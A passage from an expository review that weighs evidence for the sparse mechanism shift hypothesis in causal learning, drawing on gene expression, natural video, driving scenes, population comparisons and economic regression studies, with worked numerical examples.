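| Linear | Median | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Nonlinear | Mean | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Nonlinear | Median | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

The independence test remained reliable only for linear relations summarized by the mean. Even then, causal direction became harder to recover, probably because averaging makes the noise closer to Gaussian, and a linear relation between Gaussian variables fits equally well in both directions.

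Bulk measurements add up RNA across cells, so they resemble the mean rather than the median. Whether they preserve independences therefore depends on whether genes regulate one another linearly. Luo and colleagues fitted curves to pairs of genes in four bulk datasets of 260 to 1,240 samples each and in four single-cell datasets. Most of the relations were far from linear in both kinds of data, especially the single-cell data.

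This is weaker evidence than the simulations. A curve fitted to two genes also reflects the other genes that influence them, so its shape may differ from that of the mechanism between them. For the two bulk RNA-sequencing datasets, Luo and colleagues also took logarithms after the cells had been pooled, which bends any straight-line relation that doesn't pass through zero. Still, these data provide little evidence that regulation is linear, and it would be surprising to assume so without evidence.

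### Arrows, mechanisms and shifts

A coarse model can predict the effects of actions correctly without being sparse. Theorems about preserving sparsity mostly require conditions that are hard to meet. If two genes share a regulator and have no arrow between them, linear relations keep that arrow absent in the coarse model. For a chain in which X affects Y and Y affects Z, Zhu and colleagues prove that the coarse model needs an extra arrow from X to Z unless the coarse X and Z are independent given the coarse Y. They are not independent when details of Y that the summary leaves out carry information from X to Z.

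Exact transformations don't guarantee independent mechanisms. Rubenstein and colleagues allow the noise terms of different variables to depend on each other, so a modeler can omit a common cause that nobody intervenes on. They also allow causal loops, which can appear when a system settles into equilibrium. Either feature can rule out the causal factorization, so a coarse model may pass their test without meeting the assumptions of many learning methods. Their theorems, like those of Zhu and colleagues, concern the effects of interventions and don't establish that the coarse mechanisms carry no information about one another.

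For sparse shifts, counting gives a partial answer. Suppose a system has 1,000 detailed mechanisms, which we sort into ten groups of 100, and each coarse mechanism depends only on the detailed ones in its own group. Changing one detailed mechanism then changes at most one coarse mechanism. The shops don't meet this condition, because the rule for revenue depends on how sales vary, but they would if both products had the same price.

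Even under this condition, a shift that is sparse in the detailed mechanisms can be dense in the coarse ones. If each detailed mechanism has a 1% chance of changing, independently of the others, about ten of the 1,000 change. Each group of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no changes, so on average more than six of the ten coarse mechanisms change. If all ten changes happened in the same group, only one coarse mechanism would change.

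Many of these coarse changes may be too small to notice. If a coarse mechanism averages 100 equal effects and one of them doubles, the average rises by only 1%. The same shift might therefore look sparse to a learner with little data and dense to one with more.

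## Observed changes over time: objects in natural video

Learning methods that rely on sparse changes need data in which changes are sparse, and ordinary video is an obvious place to look for it. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) measured how objects move, grow and shrink on screen. They hoped to find a regularity that would let a learner recover hidden variables, which statistical independence alone can't identify.

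The data come from two video collections, YouTube-VOS and KITTI-MOTS, in which each object has a mask marking its pixels. YouTube-VOS covers many kinds of objects, while only the pedestrians were used from KITTI-MOTS. The measurements were the changes in each mask's area and in the horizontal and vertical position of its center from one labeled frame to the next. This gave 234,652 transitions from YouTube-VOS and 82,506 from KITTI-MOTS. The number of separate movements is smaller, because the videos were cut into overlapping windows and the same movement could be counted more than once.

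To these changes they fitted a *generalized Laplace distribution*, in which the probability of a change Δ is proportional to

exp(−λ |Δ|^α)

The rate λ sets the typical size of changes, and the shape α sets the balance between small and large ones. A shape of 2 gives a Gaussian, and smaller values give sparser distributions, with more tiny changes and a few very large ones. The table also gives the kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are and is 3 for a Gaussian.

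| Quantity | Shape, YouTube-VOS | Shape, KITTI-MOTS | Kurtosis, YouTube-VOS | Kurtosis, KITTI-MOTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 0.52 | 0.59 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| Vertical position | 0.55 | 0.69 | 35.6 | 65.4 |
| Area | 0.44 | 0.45 | 76.5 | 68.9 |

With a shape parameter of 0.5, about 28% of changes are smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with 8% for a Gaussian. About 2.2% are larger than three standard deviations, compared with 0.3%. So an object on screen usually moves very little and occasionally jumps.

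The observed changes are changes in the values of variables. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is about changes in mechanisms, such as those that might distinguish two populations. A ball can roll across the screen while the rule governing its motion stays the same. We could treat each jump as an intervention, but the masks don't show what caused it.

### Why sparse changes can single out axes

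Suppose the horizontal and vertical changes in a ball's position are independent and Gaussian with equal variances. The probability of a move then depends only on its squared length, Δx² + Δy². Rotating the axes doesn't change the length, so a learner has no reason to prefer horizontal and vertical axes to tilted ones.

If the shape is 0.5, the probability depends on √|Δx| + √|Δy| instead. For the ball, this sum is √10, or about 3.2. On axes tilted by 45 degrees, the same move is 7.1 pixels along each axis and the sum is about 5.3. A larger sum means a lower probability, so with λ = 1 the tilted axes make the move about nine times less likely. A learner trained mostly on horizontal and vertical jumps will therefore fit them best with horizontal and vertical axes.

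Klindt and colleagues prove a general version for any shape parameter α below 2. Any alternative variables that reproduce the same pairs of images must preserve the length of every state vector and the distance between successive states, measured with the exponent α. Rotations meet both conditions when α is 2, but when α is below 2, only reordering the variables and flipping their signs does. The theorem assumes that the factors change independently, that they share the same α and λ, and that no two states produce the same image.

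They also trained a neural network that assumes changes follow a Laplace distribution, which has a shape of 1. On pedestrian masks about 0.15 seconds apart, its variables had an average correlation of 0.80 with the measured positions and areas. A version that gave the same weight to a Gaussian assumption reached 0.78, and scores varied by about 0.06 between training runs. The Laplace assumption helped much more on artificial images whose factors did follow Laplace changes, scoring 0.70 against 0.49 for the Gaussian. At least at this time gap, the results on real masks provide little evidence that learning worked because of the sparse assumption.

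### One at a time or all at once

The measured shapes describe each quantity alone, so they don't show that few quantities change at once. Suppose we watch an object's position and size for 100 steps, and each jumps in ten of them. The jumps could be independent, or they could always coincide:

| What jumps | Steps if independent (on average) | Steps if always together |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81 | 90 |
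| Position only | 9 | 0 |
| Size only | 9 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 10 |

The histogram of position changes looks the same in both cases, as does the histogram of size changes. But in the first case, 18 of the 19 steps with any jump involve a single factor, while in the second case none do.

In the second case, a learner that looks for sparse changes could even prefer the wrong variables. Suppose position and size always jump together, each by 10 units up or down, in independent directions. If both move in the same direction, only their sum changes. If they move in opposite directions, only their difference changes. Each jump therefore changes one variable if the learner uses the sum and difference, and two if it uses position and size.

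Klindt and colleagues report that when objects move in natural video, their position and apparent size typically both change, and their plots show more joint changes than independence would produce. To test whether this matters, they combined, for example, the horizontal movement from one clip with the vertical movement from another, which removed the dependence but preserved each quantity's distribution. The network's average correlation with the true factors was 0.53 on the shuffled data and 0.49 on the original, and the difference wasn't significant. On a version with discrete values, several scores were better with the natural dependence. The dependence therefore didn't obviously hurt, but the low correlations show that the network hadn't recovered the factors well in either case.

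Histograms can also look sparse simply because they pool objects that move at different speeds. Suppose every object's changes are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 pixel for 90% of objects and 10 pixels for the other 10%. The pooled changes have a kurtosis of about 25, the same as a generalized Laplace distribution with a shape of 0.5. If the fast objects are equally fast in all directions, the pooled distribution has no preferred axes. Such a mixture would produce extra joint changes like those in the plots, although other kinds of dependence could too.

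*Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) shows that when factors change in groups that never overlap, a learner can separate the groups from one another but not the factors within a group. If position and size always change together, for example, the learner can recover the pair but not position or size individually. If instead some changes affect position and size and others affect size and color, the learner can identify size, because it is the only factor the two groups share.

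### Screen, room and road

Some of the joint changes come from describing objects by where they appear in the image. For example, a pedestrian 10 meters ahead of the camera and one meter to the right of its central line might appear 100 pixels from the middle of the image. If the pedestrian walks forward to 8 meters, staying one meter to the right, only the depth changes in three-dimensional coordinates. In the image, the horizontal position changes to 125 pixels and the area grows by 56%.

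Three-dimensional coordinates aren't always sparser, however. If the same pedestrian walks directly away from the lens, the depth and the sideways distance grow, but the position in the image stays the same and only the area shrinks. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured two-dimensional projections and that the KITTI-MOTS masks lack the depth data needed to compare these with three-dimensional coordinates.

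*HD-EPIC* (Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues, 2025) used cameras on glasses to record 41.3 hours of unscripted activity in the kitchens of nine homes, and located the objects within three-dimensional digital copies of the rooms. It labeled about 19,900 object movements, lasting 9 seconds on average. Dividing the total time in motion by the length of the recordings gives an average of about 1.2 objects moving at a time. Of the movements, 28% covered at most 10 centimeters and 8% covered at least two meters.

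A kitchen contains far more than one or two movable objects, so these changes are sparse. But that is probably because a cook has only two hands, so the sparsity is evidence about the available actions at least as much as about kitchens. The count also covers only movement, and everything on the stove may be getting hotter while the cook carries one pan.

The glasses moved with the cook's head, so most of the stationary objects would have shifted in the raw video. The same problem arises in driving. If a car travels at 10 meters per second and its laser scanner takes ten scans per second, each new scan shows every parked car one meter farther back along the road relative to the scanner. *ICP-Flow* (2024) describes the standard remedy, which is to subtract the vehicle's own motion so that the background appears stationary.

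With that correction, very little of a street is moving. *Dynamic 3D Scene Analysis by Point Cloud Accumulation* (2022) found that in two large driving datasets, Waymo and nuScenes, the median share of laser points on moving objects was 3.5% in one and 2.4% in the other. Roughly three quarters of the things that could move, such as vehicles, were standing still. The share depends on what counts as moving. *Floxels* (2025) sets the threshold at 0.5 meters per second, so a car moving at 0.4 meters per second counts as static, although it would cover 24 meters in a minute.

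The road is therefore a much better reference point than the car if we want sparse changes. Someone who thinks sparsity belongs to the world can point out that parked cars stay still relative to the road whatever threshold we choose. But a learner has to separate its own motion from everything else before it can benefit from this sparsity. Klindt and colleagues used pedestrian videos from a camera on a car and analyzed each object separately. When the car turned, all the pedestrians in view shifted together, which separate histograms can't reveal.

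### What counts as one object

Klindt and colleagues also started with objects that annotators had already picked out. Moving an object along one coordinate can change hundreds of pixels, as with the finger and the falling cube.

Describing the parts of objects instead of whole objects can make changes dense again. The center of a pedestrian's mask drifts smoothly down the street, but if the same person is described by the angles of the hips, knees and elbows, almost all of those angles change at every step. The masks also hide some changes. Klindt and colleagues could not accurately estimate an object's orientation from its mask, so an object that turned on the spot could seem unchanged.

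### How long a step lasts

The YouTube-VOS labels are a sixth of a second apart, and neighboring KITTI-MOTS frames are about a twentieth of a second apart on average. If successive changes were independent, their sum over a longer gap would be close to Gaussian, and the sparsity would disappear. Klindt and colleagues found that the shape parameter for pedestrians stayed below 1 at every gap they tested, including those of about a second. Successive changes aren't independent, since someone who is walking now will probably still be walking a moment later.

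The number of factors that change still grows with the gap between frames. If position and size each have a 10% chance of jumping at every step, independently of each other and of earlier steps, both jump in 1% of single steps. Over ten steps, each has a 65% chance of having jumped at least once, and there is a 42% chance that both have.

The same is true of interactions between objects. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) point out in *SPARTAN* that a graph of all the interactions that ever occur in a scene is often close to fully connected, although few objects affect each other at any one moment. They trained a network to predict what happens next using as few connections as possible at each step. In a simulated physics game, its graphs differed from the true ones by 1.2 arrows on average, compared with 8.8 for a method that used one fixed graph. It also predicted slightly better than a similar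 network that wasn't trained to limit its connections, so the extra connections weren't needed in this game.

Simulated contacts can be extremely rare. In the video game Breakout, the paddle affects the ball only about once every 1,000 time steps, according to *Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains* (2023). *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Chuck, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports rates between 0.01% and 0.5% in many of its simulations, which include robots pushing blocks and playing air hockey. The paper defines an interaction as a case where an object would have behaved differently if another had been absent, and uses contact as the true answer when testing its method.

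These rates partly reflect how people built the simulations. Chuck and colleagues made contacts rarer by shrinking the objects. Their count must also leave out the table, which a block touches at every step, and they note that the arrows from the robot's commands are typically dense. *DDLP* (2023) sorts video datasets by whether their interactions are dense or sparse, so researchers can find either kind.

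Influences in real traffic are harder to count because nobody knows the true graph. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, asked people to watch 20-second driving segments and mark every road user that influenced the driver. Five people labeled each scene, and a road user counted if any of them marked it. On average, 13% of the road users in a scene counted, and in 93% of scenes the share was below 30%. The average probably overestimates how many road users the labelers would have agreed on, since 24% of those that counted were marked by only one person.

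However, the labelers didn't have to include influence that passed through other road users. If a driver is behind a queue of five cars and the first one brakes, only the car directly in front of the driver counts as an influence. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) criticizes the labels for overlooking such indirect effects. Leaving them out is reasonable if we want to count only direct causes, but which causes are direct depends on the other variables in the model and the length of a time step.

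## Observed differences between populations: few mechanisms or many

Video shows how variables change, but it is poor evidence about how often mechanisms change. We can instead compare populations, such as patients in two hospitals or workers in two states, and count the mechanisms that differ between them.

### What a test needs

To count the mechanisms that differ between populations, we need a causal graph, because otherwise we don't know which conditional distributions are mechanisms. We also need several environments, since any one pair might be unusual. The count can also depend on how we compare the environments. Suppose each of ten mechanisms has a 10% chance of taking a new form in each environment. Two environments will then differ in about two mechanisms on average. Across 20 environments, about nine of the ten will change at least once, so the same shifts look sparse when we compare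 pairs and dense when we pool all 20.

We also need enough data to tell a mechanism that hasn't changed from one whose change is too small to detect. Suppose all ten mechanisms change, each moving the average of its variable by a tenth of a standard deviation. A standard test with a 5% false alarm rate would give these results on average:

| People sampled in each population | Changes detected, out of ten |
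|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 | 10 |

With 100 people per population, a researcher would conclude that the shift was sparse even though every mechanism had changed. Finding few changes is therefore weak evidence that a shift is sparse unless the study could have detected small changes.

### Counting changed mechanisms

Perry and colleagues turn the count into a number, the *Mechanism Shift Score*. For a candidate graph G, it is

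MSS(G) = the number of cases in which p(x_j | pa_j) differs between two environments

where the count covers every variable x_j and every pair of environments, and G determines the parents pa_j. As in the rain example, the method picks the graph with the fewest changes, which is the one with the lowest score.

Testing for sparse shifts with a method that looks for the fewest changes is only partly circular. Perry and colleagues prove that no graph gives a lower count of changes than the true one, even when shifts are dense, provided the tests are perfect, there are no coincidental cancellations and any hidden common causes stay fixed within each environment. The method needs sparse shifts only to distinguish the true graph from the others. If every mechanism changes between every pair of environments, all the graphs tie, but the count they share is still correct.

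Real tests can miss changes, however. In one simulation with two variables, both mechanisms changed, so the method should have been unable to tell cause from effect. It could still find the right direction because its tests weren't powerful enough to detect both changes. Perry and colleagues note that the method can therefore be useful under dense shifts if only a few changes are large enough to detect. This helps someone looking for the causal graph, but it makes a low score weaker evidence that few mechanisms changed.

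Perry and colleagues applied the score to a well-known dataset on 11 proteins in human immune cells. Experimenters had perturbed the cells in different ways across nine environments and measured roughly 700 to 900 cells in each. Perry and colleagues took the links between proteins from an earlier study and used the score only to choose the direction of each link. Most of the directions matched the earlier study, and the mismatches involved links that other researchers also dispute.

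Even with the best graph, though, about 8.9 of the 11 mechanisms changed between two environments on average. Perry and colleagues call this relatively high but say it satisfies their assumption of sparse shifts, which only requires one mechanism to stay the same. A shift that changes 81% of the mechanisms would ordinarily be called dense. The researchers suggest that violated assumptions may have inflated the number. For example, the method assumes there are no feedback loops, but protein networks contain them.

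### Changes in the outcome given the inputs

Most datasets come without a causal graph, so researchers usually divide the variables into inputs X and an outcome Y, and ask whether populations differ in P(X), a covariate shift, or in P(Y | X), a conditional shift. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, examined 172 pairs of populations from eight tabular datasets. In the 2025 revision, they report that conditional shifts were the most common, although machine-learning research has focused on covariate shifts. Algorithms designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones.

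This is good evidence against assuming that P(Y | X) stays the same, but it doesn't refute sparse mechanism shift. One reason is that changing a single mechanism can change P(Y | X). That mechanism could be the one that produces the outcome or, if the inputs are effects of the outcome, the outcome's frequency, as when a rainier season raised the chance of rain given a wet pavement.

A missing variable can have the same effect. Suppose that in each of two cities, 60% of people who live near their workplace cycle there, compared with 10% of everyone else. In the first city, 80% of people live near work, and in the second, 20% do. If a dataset records age and income but not distance, and distance is unrelated to both, the share of cyclists in every age and income group is 50% in the first city and 20% in the second. The effect of distance on cycling is identical in the two cities, but the dataset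 appears to show a large conditional shift.

Conversely, a pure covariate shift need not be sparse. A dataset with 20 inputs and one outcome has 21 mechanisms if the inputs cause the outcome, and all 20 input mechanisms could change while P(Y | X) stays the same. Splitting the distribution into P(X) and P(Y | X) therefore doesn't show how many mechanisms changed.

We can sometimes find out whether a missing variable is responsible. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a model's loss of accuracy into a part due to changes in X and a part due to changes in Y given X. It applies the method to models that predict employment from census data. One remedy it considers is to use knowledge of the subject to identify a missing variable and collect data on it. In the cycling example, measuring distance would replace the conditional shift with a covariate shift.

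### Whether causal predictors transfer better

If the mechanism for an outcome stays the same across populations, a model that predicts the outcome from its direct causes should keep working when the causes become more or less common. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics by training models on one group of people or places and testing them on another.

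They used existing research to sort the inputs for each task by their relation to the outcome. For diabetes, they counted education, sex, marital status and former smoking as causes. They called obesity and diet "arguably causal", because both affect diabetes but a diagnosis also changes how people live. They counted high blood pressure and heart disease as effects.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every available input were more accurate than models that used only causes of the outcome, both on the original population and on the new one. They also lost less accuracy, or about as much, when moved to the new population. The one apparent exception was predicting hospital deaths, where the causal model lost less accuracy only because it predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In the five tasks that had inputs classed as effects of the outcome, adding those inputs to a model that used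 only causes improved accuracy on the new population.

Higher accuracy alone is weak evidence about whether mechanisms are stable. Suppose a cause predicts a disease correctly 65% of the time in each of two towns, while a symptom does so 90% of the time in one town and 80% in the other. The symptom's relation to the disease is less stable, but we should still use the symptom because it predicts better in both towns. Nastl and Hardt point out that causal predictors are best in the worst case, and their simulations suggest that populations have to differ a lot before this advantage matters. They also chose causes conservatively. For hospital deaths, they counted only five of 7,491 inputs as clear causes, which left out a great deal of information.

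The loss of accuracy seems more relevant because a model based on a stable mechanism should presumably lose less, though accuracy can fall even when the mechanism is perfectly stable. Suppose 10% of nonsmokers and 45% of smokers have a disease in both of two towns. A model that uses only smoking status will predict that everyone is healthy, because most people in both groups are. If 20% of people smoke in the first town and 60% in the second, the model's accuracy falls from 83% to 69%. Accuracy may often have fallen this way, because in seven of the 16 tasks the models based on causes essentially predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

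So the study is strong evidence that causal predictors have little practical advantage in datasets like these, but weaker evidence that the outcome's mechanism changes. It also concerns only one mechanism per dataset, so it doesn't show how many others changed. Nastl and Hardt give a more direct example of a causal effect that varies between populations. Smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but they improved them much less in California.

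### A model in which everything changes a little

Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, assume the opposite. They consider research teams that try to replicate a study using the same protocol. No team deliberately changes anything, so differences between their data probably come from many small errors that affect every part of the study. This is a reasonable argument for expecting dense shifts, but not a measurement of them.

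Their model divides a target population into m equally large pieces, each containing similar cases. To produce a new population, it multiplies the size of every piece by a random positive weight, then rescales the sizes to total 100%. The weights of different pieces are independent, but two populations can have related weights, so a dataset from California may deviate from the target in much the same way as one from Washington.

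Now take any quantity φ, such as a person's height or whether they have a job. Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove a *distributional central limit theorem*. For many pieces and even larger samples, it implies that

√m × (average of φ in the new population − average of φ in the target) ≈ Normal(0, s² × Var(φ))

Here s is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average, and Var(φ) is the variance of φ in the target population. Unlike the error in an ordinary central limit theorem, the error here doesn't shrink as we sample more people, because the populations really differ.

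The values of s and m are the same for every quantity. If m is 400 and s is 1, every average typically shifts by a twentieth of the quantity's standard deviation. Average height shifts by about 0.35 centimeters if its standard deviation is 7 centimeters, and a share of 50% shifts by about 2.5 percentage points. Conditional averages also shift, and by more in small groups. In a group that makes up a tenth of the population, the average outcome typically shifts by about 0.16 of its standard deviation within that group.

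In this model P(X) and P(Y | X) both change, and the size of one change helps predict the size of the other. If mechanisms shift independently, the change in P(X) should not help predict the change in P(Y | X). We can test which is true by measuring both changes in many populations. Replication projects suit this test because many teams measure the same variables in the same way.

### Gene activity and incomes

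Jeong and Rothenhäusler's main evidence comes from GTEx, a project that measured gene activity in 44 human tissues from 450 donors. They treated each tissue as a separate population, picked 1,000 random pairs of genes, and calculated how strongly the two genes' activities in each pair varied together in each tissue. They then checked whether pairs that varied together in one tissue also did so in another.

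For some pairs of tissues, the relationship was close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.708, so the values in one tissue accounted for 71% of the variation in the other. For others, R² was only 0.017. In the model, similar tissues can have correlated weights, which explains the difference. Another, more ordinary explanation is that similar tissues regulate their genes in similar ways, which we would expect whether the differences between tissues came from many mechanisms or few.

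The model also makes a more specific prediction, that the standardized differences between a tissue and the target follow a bell curve. They did when the target was the brain's cortex. If only a few isolated genes had behaved differently, most of the random pairs would show almost no difference and a few would show a large one. The bell curve is therefore evidence against a shift limited to a few measured genes. It doesn't rule out a single unmeasured cause that affects thousands of genes by varying amounts, because those effects could also form a bell curve.

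The other test was to predict people's incomes from census data. Jeong and Rothenhäusler trained a model on data from California, then gradually added data from Puerto Rico, and tested it on each of the other states. They compared three ways of weighting the training data:

- They gave everyone equal weight.
- They gave more weight to people whose recorded characteristics were common in the target state, which is the right correction for a covariate shift.
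- They gave one weight to all of California and another to all of Puerto Rico, chosen so that the mix of about 500 occupations matched the target state as closely as possible.

For Texas, a little data from Puerto Rico made all three methods more accurate. With more data, the first two became less accurate, while the third stayed accurate. For Washington, even a little data from Puerto Rico made the first two less accurate, and the third gave that data almost no weight. The other states resembled either Texas or Washington.

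The failure of the second method suggests that incomes differ between these places even among people with the same recorded characteristics. One changed mechanism could explain this. If the only difference were that every job paid less in Puerto Rico, leaving out its data would improve a model for Washington. But the third method had no income data from the target state and used the mix of occupations to infer which data would help predict income. Its success suggests that places with a similar mix of occupations also have similar rules for income, as we would expect if shifts affect everything at once.

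This evidence is limited because the experiment had only two sources of training data. California and Puerto Rico differ in many ways, and a method that weighted them by almost any measure of economic similarity might have done as well. Jeong and Rothenhäusler also accept that real shifts may combine a few large changes with many small ones, and leave such mixed models for future work.

### Studies that build sparsity in

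*Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (Garg, Stettler and colleagues, 2026) applies the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis to opinion surveys. The model explains people's answers by a few hidden concepts that affect one another. Countries can differ in the mechanisms that produce the concepts, but a given combination of concepts leads to the same distribution of answers in every country.

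On the World Values Survey from 2017 to 2022, the model learned concepts that the researchers interpret as economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism. In the model, the first two affect the third. These concepts fit a well-known map of cultural differences between countries. In US survey data, where the environments were regions and degrees of urbanization, the model learned little more than a single political divide.

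The concepts seem sensible, but the study provides little evidence about whether cultural shifts are sparse, because its Bayesian model starts with a *prior*, a set of assumptions made before the data are considered, that favors explanations in which few mechanisms change. Enough data could outweigh the prior, so a sparse result isn't guaranteed, but testing for sparsity would require comparing the model with one whose prior favors dense shifts.

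The prior also excludes changes that are too small to detect. Garg and colleagues measure the size of a change by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. If the probability of holding a view moves from 50% to 52%, the divergence is about 0.0008. If it moves to 70% instead, the divergence is 0.087, about a hundred times as large. With a threshold of 0.01, the model could represent the second change but not the first. This makes sense for a model that people want to interpret, but it means the model can't represent a shift like Jeong and Rothenhäusler's, in which every mechanism moves by a small amount.

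If a survey question means something slightly different in two languages, people with the same values will answer it differently. Because of its assumption about answers, the model has to attribute that difference to the hidden concepts, so a change in one question's wording could look like a change in a country's culture.

In *Do Real-World Datasets Contain Natural Experiments?*, Gare, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) look for interventions in ordinary datasets. They treat a disease or a fraud as an intervention on a normal system, as when a virus infects healthy lungs. Their method learns one causal graph for the whole dataset, but lets the mechanism of the class label differ between groups, such as healthy and sick people. It then uses the graph to choose inputs for a classifier. If the classifier performs better than when all the data are treated as undisturbed, they take this as a sign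 that the dataset contains a natural experiment.

They found this in three of 11 datasets. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one percentage, with the spread across four training splits.

| Dataset | Label treated as an intervention | Same method, no intervention | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 81.00 ± 2.05 | 79.06 ± 1.13 | 80.26 ± 1.02 |
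| Higgs (particle physics) | 62.13 ± 0.91 | 60.60 ± 0.88 | 61.76 ± 0.78 |
| Credit card fraud | 99.91 ± 0.01 | 99.88 ± 0.03 | 99.90 ± 0.01 |

In all three, the advantage over the best other method is no larger than the spread, so these results could easily be due to chance. Even a clearer difference would not support sparse shifts, because Gare and colleagues assume that the intervention acts only on the label and don't count how many mechanisms differ between the groups. Their classifier might improve because the assumption is roughly right, or because the method happened to choose better inputs.

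### When one hidden change looks like many

A defender of sparse mechanism shift can answer evidence of dense shifts by saying that we measured the wrong variables. A single hidden change might alter many of the mechanisms we can see. Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026), in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, show how this can happen and propose a way to detect it.

A hidden common cause can make one changed mechanism look like many. Suppose air pollution worsens both asthma and heart disease, and nobody records it. If pollution rises in one city, the measured mechanisms for both diseases change, even though pollution affects the body as before. If pollution affected 30 measured variables, we could count 30 changed mechanisms when only one had changed.

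Selection can have a similar effect. Suppose half of a town's residents are old, and high blood pressure affects 60% of old people and 20% of young people. One clinic treats a random sample of residents. Another accepts everyone with high blood pressure but only half of those without it.

| | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are old | 50% | 57% |
| High blood pressure among old patients | 60% | 75% |
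| High blood pressure among young patients | 20% | 33% |

The clinics differ only in whom they accept, but the distribution of age and the rule relating age to blood pressure both appear to change.

Nanavati and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a change in one hidden common cause alters the measured mechanisms of exactly the variables it directly affects. A change in selection alters the mechanisms of all the variables that influence selection, including indirect causes such as age. Because the affected mechanisms change together in both cases, they look for groups of mechanisms that tend to change between the same environments.

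Suppose we compare ten mechanisms across 20 pairs of environments, and each mechanism changes in four pairs. The Mechanism Shift Score is 40 no matter which pairs those are. If all ten mechanisms change in the same four pairs, a single hidden variable is a good explanation. If the changes are scattered, we would need many hidden variables, or have to accept that the mechanisms changed separately.

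We can test the reply only if we limit how many hidden variables it may include. Suppose we compare 100 mechanisms in each of 20 populations with a baseline and record whether each has changed, which gives a table of 2,000 yes-or-no entries. Describing one hidden variable takes 120 entries, 20 for the populations in which it changed and 100 for the mechanisms it affects. If five hidden variables reproduce the table, they reduce 2,000 entries to 600, and we have learned something. A defender of sparse shifts can always add more hidden variables, but seventeen take 2,040 entries, more than the table itself, so they only repeat the data in a different form.

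The test also fails if nearly everything changes. With very large samples, a dense random shift would fill the table with "yes", and one hidden variable that changed every time would fit perfectly. Nanavati and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the underlying shifts are independent and that each mechanism, hidden or measured, differs between fewer than half of all pairs of environments. But that assumes a version of the hypothesis we wanted to test. We can use their method to find where hidden variables are likely if the underlying shifts are sparse, but not to establish that the shifts are sparse.

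When everything changes, the sizes of the changes may still be informative. If a single hidden variable is responsible and its changes are small, the measured changes should be proportional. A city with twice the increase in pollution should have roughly twice the change in both asthma and heart disease. If the mechanisms shift separately, we can infer little from a large change in one about the size of the others. But Jeong and Rothenhäusler's model allows correlated populations, and if the correlation is strong enough, it also predicts nearly proportional changes. We would need many populations that aren't closely related to tell the two explanations apart.

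The most convincing test is to find and measure the proposed hidden variable. If one variable accounts for a dense shift, adding it to the model should make most of the other mechanisms stable again, as adding distance did for cycling. This could plausibly work for gene activity, because a person's brain and fat cells have nearly the same DNA, and a modest number of regulators could produce much of the difference between them. But there is no obvious single variable to test for incomes in California and Puerto Rico.

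Even if the search succeeded, sparsity would still depend on what the learner records. A learner with data on air pollution would find one change between two cities, while a learner with only medical records would find a change in every disease that pollution affects.

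## Statistical tests of sparsity in economic and social data

Economists often have hundreds of variables that might help explain a single outcome. Many now use statistical methods that assume only a few of these variables matter. Two groups of economists have tested that assumption. It concerns how many variables an equation needs, which is a different question from how many mechanisms differ between populations.

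### Regression with many predictors

A linear regression predicts an outcome y from variables x_1 to x_p:

y = β_1 x_1 + … + β_p x_p + error

*Ordinary least squares* picks the coefficients β that minimize the sum of squared errors. With as many predictors as observations, it can fit the data perfectly and still predict new cases badly, because the coefficients have adapted to noise. The *lasso* discourages this by minimizing

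sum of squared errors + λ × (|β_1| + … + |β_p|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Ridge regression* penalizes the squares of the coefficients instead. Suppose three uncorrelated predictors have least-squares coefficients of 3, 0.5 and −0.2. A lasso might move each one toward zero by 1, stopping at zero, which gives 2, 0 and 0. A ridge regression might halve them, giving 1.5, 0.25 and −0.1. The lasso therefore selects predictors, while ridge regression only shrinks their coefficients. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes the trade-off: sparse regression biases the coefficients, as in the drop from 3 to 2, but they vary less from sample to sample.

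A causal graph with few arrows can produce a prediction equation with many nonzero coefficients. Suppose the unmeasured state of the economy is the only direct cause of each of 100 indicators and of next month's industrial production. Each indicator is a noisy reading of the economy, so the best prediction of production uses all 100. If all the variables respond equally to the economy and half of each indicator's variance is noise, every coefficient is 1/101. *L2-relaxation for Economic Prediction* (2025) develops a method for dense equations that arise from hidden factors like this one.

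Nastl and Hardt found that effects, like causes, can be useful predictors. The best equation for diagnosing a disease with one cause and 50 symptoms may therefore need all 51 variables.

### Six datasets and one sparse equation

In *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (2021), Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri used a method that allows both selection and shrinkage. Their prior makes each coefficient exactly zero with probability 1 − q and otherwise draws it from a bell curve centered on zero. A low q makes the equation sparse, and a narrow bell curve shrinks the coefficients. They treated every q between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand, then calculated which values were most probable given the data.

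| Outcome | Candidate predictors | Observations | Most probable share of predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 | About 23% |
| Economic growth across countries | 60 | 90 | Close to 100% |
| Return on the US stock market above Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | 100%, but very uncertain |
| Returns on individual US stocks | 144 | 1.4 million | Intermediate |
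| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Very low |
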